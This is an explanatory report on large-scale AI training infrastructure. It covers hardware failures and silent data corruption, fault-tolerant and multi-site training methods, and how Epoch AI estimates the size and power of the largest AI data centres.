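A crash usually produces an error message, and ByteDance's engineers can often detect one within a minute. A job that hangs may produce no messages until the software times out, typically after 30 or 60 minutes. Hangs made up about 10% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted in three months of ByteDance training jobs of all sizes. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. The company's system now removes a whole group of suspect machines if it can't quickly find the faulty one, because replacing some healthy machines is less wasteful than leaving thousands of chips idle.

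Slow hardware can hold back a run for longer than failed hardware, because the run keeps going. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing background tasks and network problems slowed training by 35% on average. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day, because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds.

### Silent errors

Some faulty chips keep running at full speed but give wrong answers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as incorrect results without any hardware indication of a fault. Chips have built-in protection against many errors, but faults in unprotected circuits can go undetected.

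Averaging gradients spreads one replica's error to the others. If one of two replicas calculates a gradient of 1.8 and a fault turns the other's 2.2 into 2,200, both use the average, 1,100.9. Their parameters remain identical, so comparing the replicas afterwards would not reveal the error.

Errors this large are at least likely to disturb training visibly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), some faults deliberately introduced into pre-training caused sudden rises in the model's prediction error or produced invalid numbers. Small errors are more worrying in a way, because they can alter gradients and parameters without stopping the run. Their cumulative effect on the finished model is still poorly understood, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Kokolis and colleagues report that silent errors rarely led to complaints from users of Meta's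 research clusters, though complaints would only cover errors that users noticed.

Google expected silent errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta logged six in 54 days of training, or one every nine days. In its later 32,000-chip job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from silent errors and invalid numbers to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

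Engineers find these faults mainly by repeating calculations. Meta runs the same short training job on individual servers, with settings that make the result exactly reproducible, and looks for servers whose results differ. Google repeats any suspicious training step immediately. While training Gemini 2.5, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about 15 errors per 100,000 training steps, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google now finds a faulty chip in a few minutes instead of many hours.

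Google's recent Ironwood chips also repeat a random sample of their calculations whenever the relevant circuits would otherwise be idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that this has exposed defective chips that had passed every other test.

Silent errors can also corrupt checkpoints. If engineers discover an error an hour late, every checkpoint saved in that hour may contain it, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint.

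### Training on without the failed replica

Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart with 100,000 chips took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with the normal 20 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes of each cycle for training, or 44%.

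Meta's solution is to drop only the affected replica. If a replica fails to respond for 60 seconds, the others remove it from the gradient exchange. The chips within each remaining replica then check whether they have all finished exchanging gradients. If so, they update their parameters and go on to the next step. Otherwise, they retry the current step. Meta had to write its own exchange software to do this. The software uses the servers' ordinary processors to manage the connections, and it can add or remove a replica without restarting everything.

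Meanwhile, the failed replica restarts on replacement hardware and has to catch up with the others, which have kept training. Suppose the healthy replicas are working on step 100. The returning replica copies their state as it stood after step 99 directly from their machines, and at the end of step 100 it contributes a gradient of zero, which doesn't change the sum. It then receives the same sum as the others and applies the same update to the same parameters, so all of them start step 101 in the same state.

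Meta tested this once at full scale, with 98,000 H100s divided into 12 replicas, by deliberately killing one replica. Training continued on the remaining 11 with no loss of speed per chip. Salpekar and colleagues report that the total stall fell from 10 minutes to 3. They assume that a replica still needs 10 minutes to recover, but that the other 11 can work for 7 of them:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

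The paper prints 11/18 where this formula has 11/12, but only 11/12 gives the reported 80%.

The 3-minute figure is also somewhat optimistic. In the test, training stalled for about 3 minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Meta traced 90 seconds of this to a software bug and a system that prevents sudden changes in power use. The company had a solution for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

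The assumed failure rate matters even more. If failures came every 30 minutes, the interval estimated from the Llama 3 log, effective training time would be 67% with ordinary restarts, rather than 44%, and 88% with Meta's method. The gain would still be large. However, Meta's calculation for ordinary restarts leaves out the steps that the run has to repeat, so it overstates the effective training time under the old method.

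Google had already used a similar approach for Gemini 2.5, though it published fewer details. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour. The system continued with fewer chips, at about 97% of its normal speed, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more.

Dropping replicas might make the model learn less well, since each step processes less data while a replica is missing. Meta tested this on 256 H100s by training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. The researchers began removing replicas after the first 200 billion tokens. In the harshest tests, they removed three at once for 4,000 steps at a time. They compared the models' prediction error with that of an undisturbed run, and tested the models on code, reasoning, mathematics and general text that was not in the training data.

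Progress fluctuated after the failures, but the models returned to the level of the undisturbed run. Scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working made the fluctuations smaller. This is decent evidence for small models. Salpekar and colleagues concede that it is questionable whether the result extends to full scale, where almost no company could afford to train the same model twice for comparison.

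### From installed chips to useful work

A site's chips do less work than their number suggests. Some are spares. An Ironwood system has 9,216 chips, and when it runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each, the remaining 1,024 can replace failed ones. The chips assigned to a run also lose time to stalls and repeated steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks, so about 89% of the time went to useful work. ByteDance reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips, and Meta reports 95% to 97% for its job on 32,000.

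If developers measured utilisation while the run was working normally, these losses are in addition to those already reflected in the utilisation figure. At 40% utilisation and 80% effective training time, a cluster delivers 32% of its theoretical peak. An outsider who estimates the computation from the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run, but ignores interruptions, would overestimate it by 3% for ByteDance's job, about 12% for Gemini 2.5, and 25% for a run at Meta's projected 80%.

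## Can one training run be spread over several sites?

Developers already train single models across several buildings, mainly because one building rarely has enough power. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes 83,000 GPUs in five buildings of 30 megawatts each. Earlier, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres and dug new fibre trenches for a cluster of 129,000 H100s, according to Converge Digest. There is less public evidence of training across distant sites, although calculations suggest it would work.

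### Why developers look beyond one location

Training clusters could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* That is more than the capacity of the largest US power plant. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

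Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single huge customer, because AI demand could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. Companies can generate electricity on site, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of its own off-grid generation.

Smaller sites can use existing power capacity. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for instance, runs only when local demand peaks and has about 800 megawatts to spare. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

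A developer could instead train at one smaller site for longer, but a run that takes 100 days at 10 gigawatts would take 1,000 days at one gigawatt, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished.

### How much data has to travel

Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model with data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes half of every batch. At 2 bytes per gradient, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, to the other at every step.

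Optical fibres carry many signals at once on different wavelengths of light. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on a pair of fibres, one for each direction. This gives 51.2 trillion bits per second each way, so the transfer takes 0.31 seconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, as on Meta's 98,000-chip system, the exchange lengthens it by at most 1.6%, so a single pair of fibres would be enough.

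Tensor parallelism would fail over the same distance. In the trillion-parameter layout from 2021, each server makes 4,096 exchanges during a step of about 100 seconds (four per layer, for two layers and 512 micro-batches). A delay of 5 milliseconds per exchange would add at least 20 seconds to the step, and laying more fibres would not reduce it. Each site therefore has to keep a complete copy of the model and process its own share of the data.

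### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI worked through a much larger hypothetical case, in which a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs and train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token. At 30% utilisation, the run would take 100 days and use about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that this is 100 times as much as for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time.

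| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per step | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Size of the gradients | 72 trillion × 16 bits | 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits |
| Transfer at 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits per second | 1.15 ÷ 6 | 0.19 seconds |
| Delay around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.02 seconds |

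The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of a step. Traffic runs both ways around the ring, so each direction carries roughly as much data as the gradients contain, instead of almost twice that. The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that none of the exchange overlaps with computation.

Each link needs about 120 pairs of fibres. Epoch AI estimates that the cable and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, a total of $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips more than $150 billion.

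The network estimate has no separate entry for transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, every link needs 7,500 at each end, and the ring needs 345,000. At $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. That is several times Epoch AI's whole network budget, but only about 1.5% of the cost of the buildings and racks.

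The assumption about batch size matters more. Epoch AI extrapolated the figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments on the critical batch size, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of at most 63 million. If 63 million were the limit for this run too, it would need 32 million steps, and each would have to finish in 0.27 seconds. Exchanges of 0.22 seconds would then lengthen the run by about 80% unless they overlapped with computation. More fibre would shorten the transfer but not the delay around the ring, which alone would be 9% of a step. So distant sites can share a very large pre-training run only if the model learns well from very large batches.

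### The case for one large site

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can get the power. Every long-distance link adds a point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints and schedules between sites. The developer also needs permits from several states, and workers and materials at each site. Crusoe, a data-centre company, says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that can grow to 10 gigawatts.

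A single campus also gives a developer a wider choice of training methods. Any method that works over long distances also works within one site, but the reverse is not true. If researchers find a better method that needs constant communication, a developer with scattered sites may be unable to use it.

Real networks may also perform worse than the calculation suggests. Epoch AI allows about a millisecond per exchange for resending damaged data, but congestion and waiting for slow participants can add more delay. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that fast links do not necessarily make two big clusters behave like one. In a test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. The gradients of a model that size would take only a tenth of a second to cross one fibre pair.

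### Google's training across data centres

Google has trained across data centres since its first Gemini models in 2023. It reported then that its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, and that it split the model across the chips in each group of 4,096 and used data parallelism between groups.

Google did the same for Gemini 2.5, using groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI suspects that this run used between 2 and 20 such groups in two to four nearby buildings, with a total power of 20 to 200 megawatts. The range is wide because Epoch AI had to guess how much computation the training took. It also guessed the location. In 2026 Google introduced a network called Virgo. Tom's Hardware reports that Google wants to treat a whole campus as one system, with separate networks for traffic between chips, servers and data centres.

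### Meta's Prometheus

Meta has published the most detail about a cluster of this kind. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, handled ordinary web traffic two years ago. The site now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in converted data centres, purpose-built halls and quickly assembled structures. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs and a gigawatt of power.

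The network has three levels. Within a rack or pair of racks, NVLink joins 72 GPUs. A building network joins these groups, and a layer that Meta calls backend aggregation joins the building networks. This top layer consists of very large switches in a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and some of the buildings it connects are more than 100 km apart, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

Traffic between buildings shares limited capacity. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the GPUs in a building could together send typically 4.5 times as much data as the links to the aggregation layer can carry. Each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection, but if all of them sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 178 gigabits, or 22 gigabytes, per second.

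That is nearly as fast as the network between servers in the 2021 layout, which was fast enough for averaging gradients but far too slow for tensor parallelism. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta's training software keeps the most urgent traffic inside the local networks and uses the links between buildings selectively.

Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits (10<sup>15</sup> bits) per second as an example of the capacity between two regions, its term for groups of data centres. That is roughly three to eight times what Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt example needs on each link, and would take about 310 to 940 fibre pairs of the kind Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI's example therefore needs no more bandwidth than a large company plans for, although Meta's figure does not show that anyone has built such a link over thousands of kilometres.

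Long cables also need switches with more memory. When a switch fills up, it sends a pause signal to the sender, but data already in the cable keeps arriving. Over 100 km, the signal takes half a millisecond to reach the sender, and the last data sent before the pause takes another half a millisecond to arrive. On an 800-gigabit connection, 100 megabytes can arrive in that time, which the switch has to store or lose. Meta therefore uses switches with large buffers for connections between aggregation layers and keeps the cables from these layers to the building networks short.

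Meta connects the aggregation switches of different regions in one of two ways. Pairing them one to one is easier to manage, but the failure of one switch can then disable a whole path. Connecting each switch to several others gives traffic more routes.

Prometheus also contains more than one generation of chip. The Catalina system has 72 GB200 GPUs in two racks, with 192 gigabytes of memory per GPU. Its successor, Clemente, has 72 GB300s in one rack, with 288 gigabytes each. A third system, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, is due to follow. If a synchronous run used several generations, the developer would have to give the faster chips more data so that all finished at about the same time. Epoch AI assumes a similar division of data between sites of different sizes.

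According to Lee and colleagues, Meta used the completed first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder. Pre-training of Muse Wonder reached more than 85% goodput, the share of potential training work that was useful. Training was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, close to the rate for Llama 3. Each group of 72 GPUs also includes eight spares, which sit idle until they are needed to replace failed ones. If Meta keeps this ratio, about 890,000 of a million GPUs would be available for training.

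This is good evidence that Meta trained frontier models at Prometheus, but it does not show how much of the cluster any one run used. The description would also fit several smaller runs in separate buildings. Meta is also working on longer-distance networks. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, mention regional backbone networks that extend beyond the aggregation layer's reach.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

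Microsoft has linked sites much farther apart, its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are separated by about 700 miles (1,100 km) according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A signal would need at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre.

Within each site, Microsoft stacks the racks on two floors to shorten the cables, and one network connects all the GPUs at 800 gigabits per second. The design can accommodate hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are nevertheless outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft built a separate optical network between its AI sites and reports adding more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year.

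Microsoft has described this network's purpose in two ways. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". *Infinite scale* describes a system that can assign pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data production and other work to different sites.

Both descriptions could be accurate even if the two sites never average gradients with each other. For instance, Atlanta could pre-train a model while Wisconsin produced data for it. The announcement doesn't name any model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites. The network probably has enough capacity for joint pre-training, but capacity is weaker evidence than Google's reports that it trained models this way.

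### Exchanging less often

A developer without private fibre has to reduce the traffic between its sites. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes to send the gradients of a trillion-parameter model, which is far too long if the sites exchange gradients after every 20-second step.

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train independently for hundreds of steps. Each site then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these changes:

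new shared value = old shared value + outer step size × average change

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.500 at two sites. After 500 local steps, it is 0.440 at one and 0.460 at the other. The changes, −0.060 and −0.040, average −0.050. With an outer step size of 1, both sites continue from 0.450. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so changes from earlier exchanges affect the current update.

If the sites exchange data every 500 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, they exchange once every 2.8 hours. Even over the 10-gigabit connection, where a transfer takes 27 minutes, this lengthens training by at most 16%.

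The main risk is that the sites' parameters diverge. Each site adjusts its parameters to its own data, and the average of two good sets of parameters isn't necessarily good. In DeepMind's original experiments, eight groups of machines that exchanged parameter changes every 500 steps matched the results of ordinary synchronous training. But the largest model in those experiments had only 400 million parameters.

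Others have since applied similar methods to much larger models. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is among the largest. Participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using a method related to DiLoCo that also compresses the changes before sending them. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, released in 2025.

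Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is unlikely to produce a frontier model. The main obstacle may be getting enough chips, since such a project has to gather them from many owners. A company that owns several large sites can afford fast fibre, so it has less reason to accept the risk of drift.

### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the machines don't need to exchange gradients at all. The work goes round in a cycle:

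1. Many separate groups of chips, each with a copy of the model, generate attempts at tasks.
2. Programs or other models score the attempts.
3. A smaller, tightly connected group of chips uses the scored attempts to calculate gradients and update the model.
4. This group sends the new parameters to the machines that generate attempts.

Ten thousand attempts of 20,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, take up only 0.8 gigabytes. The new parameters are a larger transfer, at one terabyte for a trillion-parameter model in an 8-bit format, but one fibre pair can carry that in about 0.16 seconds.

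The generating machines don't have to wait for this transfer either. They can continue with slightly outdated parameters, and the update can correct for the difference. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current version gives it 0.12, the training software multiplies that token's effect on the update by 0.12 ÷ 0.10, or 1.2. The correction works less well as the versions diverge, so developers usually limit it and discard attempts from versions that are too old.

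Older chips can generate attempts too. A slow chip produces fewer attempts but doesn't delay the others, whereas in synchronous pre-training every chip would have to wait for it. Generating attempts also takes less memory than training, because the machines store only the parameters and some working data. A trillion parameters in 8-bit format would fit on 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would hold them with some room to spare. Training the same model at 18 bytes per parameter would take about 225 H100s.

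Generating attempts can take most of the chip time, even though it requires less arithmetic than the update. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. But the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. If generation ran at 5% utilisation and the update at 40%, generation would take 73% of the chip time.

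Failures should also disrupt training less, since the other machines can carry on when one generator stops. For Muse Wonder, Meta reports more than 90% goodput in reinforcement learning, compared with more than 85% in pre-training. The difference fits this explanation, but the reinforcement-learning runs may have been smaller, which would have made them more reliable anyway.

Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, a model from the company Prime Intellect, as an example of reinforcement learning on widely scattered machines. The model shows that this arrangement works, but at 32 billion parameters it is too small to show whether the same is true at frontier scale.

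How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, and developers have published little about that. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, cost more than 10% as much as pre-training for its V3.2 model. xAI's July 2025 presentation of Grok 4 included a chart showing roughly equal computation for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Distant sites with older chips could therefore do a large part of the training computation for a model like Grok 4.

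### The largest site is no longer the limit

The capacity of a developer's largest site therefore no longer limits the size of its largest run. If two equal sites lost 5% to communication, they could do about 1.9 times as much computation as one in the same time. For reinforcement learning, the developer could add sites that would be too slow or too far away for pre-training.

Adding up all of a developer's sites would usually overestimate the size of the run, however, because some serve customers or run experiments. An outsider would also need to know which sites have fast links between them. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling equipment, but not the capacity of underground fibre.

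## How large are the largest clusters, and how do outsiders know?

Most of what the public knows about the size of the largest AI sites comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI ranked these five highest by computing capacity in late November 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | Known users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
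| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind | 637,000 | below 473 MW |

The figure for Colossus 2 corresponds to about 440,000 actual chips.

New Carlisle has the most power but comes third in computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The site has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. In a ranking by power, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is fifth, with 473 megawatts, and Pryor drops out of the top five.

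The record has risen quickly. In August 2024 the largest known site, Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 three weeks later. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus all held the record at some point before Colossus 2 took it in mid-2026. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the record holders and found that the record doubles every seven months, which means

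growth per year = 2<sup>12 ÷ 7</sup> = 3.3 times

The fit uses only about ten points, and each point is itself an estimate. To see how much this matters, the researchers randomly altered the sizes and dates 1,000 times, refitting the curve each time. Most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months.

The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, which means it has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing has grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computing per watt at the record sites has improved by very roughly 40% a year (3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4).

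In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected two sites then under construction, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, to reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each around the end of 2027, which would bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. A year with little growth in the largest site would therefore be weak evidence that growth had stopped.

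The Chinese sites in the data are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2. Much of the difference comes from the chips. Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, 18% of Colossus 2's, but its Huawei Ascend chips provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Horinger is probably not China's largest site, since Epoch AI put an Alibaba site at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The 7% figure compares only two sites, and the database covers other countries less thoroughly than the United States, so the figure is a poor guide to China's total capacity.

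### Announced, built and operating

News reports often mix up the capacity a company has announced, the capacity of the buildings it has put up and the capacity it is running. Announced capacity is the largest of the three. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a data centre in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts at first and possibly 8 gigawatts later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US*. That is roughly four to eight times the IT power of New Carlisle, though the announced figures may include cooling.

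A ranking by planned capacity looks quite different from the table above. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin first, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power projected for 2028. New Carlisle is second, followed by Stargate New Mexico and Hyperion. The last two had no operating capacity in the June data.

Even a data centre reported as "operational" may be only partly built. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle became fully operational in October 2025. Amazon planned 30 buildings and 2.2 gigawatts there, but only seven buildings were running at the time. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that they had 398 megawatts of IT power, about a fifth of the plan.

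Finished buildings may stand idle for months while workers install generators and servers. Two more halls at New Carlisle had complete roofs in early June 2026, but Epoch AI counts them as operating only from 19 October. Operating capacity is the most power a site could draw, and Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that because of maintenance and idle time.

### Finding a site

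Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained its purpose in an interview quoted by TechSpot, saying that insiders have a lot of proprietary data, "but many people do not".

The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or another database. If the location is vague, researchers look through satellite images of the area. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, found a large patch of freshly cleared land there, and compared the buildings with Amazon halls they already knew in Indiana. Some sites are found by accident, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Prometheus in Ohio.

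From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. The researchers look beside the building and on its roof for cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. They also look for rows of backup generators and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations usually look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

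Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when a company cleared the land and roofed the buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers need commercial images in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Outsiders can sometimes tell from satellite images that the equipment is running. Satellites may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI relied partly on such traces to date when three buildings at Horinger started operating. In March 2026, one building had water vapour above its cooling towers, while another had none and still had a crane over it, so the researchers did not count the second as fully operational. In May, the second building's fans were moving and cars were parked outside.

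Permits are most useful for learning about what a company has not built yet. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the number and size of the generators the company wants. Companies often install enough to power the whole site at peak load, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. If gas turbines supply the main power, the company needs a permit for those too, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. The projected power of 14 more buildings at New Carlisle is based on a permit filed in May 2026.

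However, permits record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Many local governments, particularly outside the United States, don't post permits online.

### From fans to H100-equivalents

Every watt that a chip consumes becomes heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The first step is then

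IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment also has to remove. A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

When they lack better information, the researchers assume a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

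One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document states the capacity in another form, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and one such ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

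144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The building's IT power is somewhat lower than either. With a peak PUE of 1.2, it must be between about 175 megawatts (if the towers cool everything on the site) and 210 megawatts (if they cool only the computers).

The next formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

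The overhead factors are typically 1.53 for the rest of each server and 1.14 for the IT equipment outside the servers. The last step is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's H100 equivalent.

One building at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power. Each GPU there accounts for 1,833 watts of server power, or about 2,090 watts with IT overhead, so the building has enough power for about 49,300 GPUs. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per GPU, that is about 125,000 H100-equivalents. The site's November total works out to 127,000 H100-equivalents per 103 megawatts, which is within 2% of this estimate.

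If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its power from that number. They trust this estimate more than one based on cooling equipment, but owners seldom publish chip counts.

Outsiders often don't know the type of chip either, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two TPU generations. A wrong guess matters because a megawatt of Nvidia chips at Abilene provides over 50% more computing power than a megawatt of Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

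### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, estimated at 1,037 megawatts, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene both fall within that range, so the order of the top three by power is uncertain.

For Abilene, the researchers had six sources for facility power per building, including direct reports of power capacity and estimates based on cooling and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers chose 147 as the most trustworthy. That choice was a judgement call, and the highest figure was 29% larger.

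The cooling model has done well so far. In the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases they had a comparison value, such as a chip count, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. These matches are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the researchers had used the same comparison values to adjust it, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity can be as much as double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

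The worst published mistake was at Fairwater Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it removes much more heat per fan than equipment that only blows air past hot coils. As a result, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because that figure is unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed.

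Some buildings have no external cooling that the model can measure. Amazon's standard design is the main example, and New Carlisle, the largest site in the world by power, uses it. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle relies heavily on that remark, matching the number to the seven buildings then in operation. The estimate adds about 57 megawatts for each of the next nine buildings, the same as for each of the first seven, which suggests that Epoch AI assumed they were alike.

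New Carlisle has no fans to watch, so the researchers also use a rule of thumb to estimate its opening dates, which is that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. For the two newest halls, they added four months because surrounding equipment was unfinished. In June 2026 they expected these halls to start that month, but they later moved the date to October. The most recent high-resolution image of the site was from 3 June.

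Estimates for other sites have also changed. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, about a third more than Epoch's current figure. It listed Prometheus at 676 megawatts, which would still rank fourth in the world by power, but Prometheus is not in the top five on the November list. It helps to include the date when quoting any of these numbers.

Forecasts are harder than estimates of what already exists. When it launched the database, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. Its later figures for IT power, multiplied by the usual PUE, allow a rough check:

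| Site | Forecast of November 2025 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | not by November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not by November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | by November 2026 at the latest |

At least four of the five forecasts were too early. The same organisation made both the forecasts and the later estimates, so the check is not independent, but that is unlikely to have made the forecasts look worse.

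### Missing sites and unknown tenants

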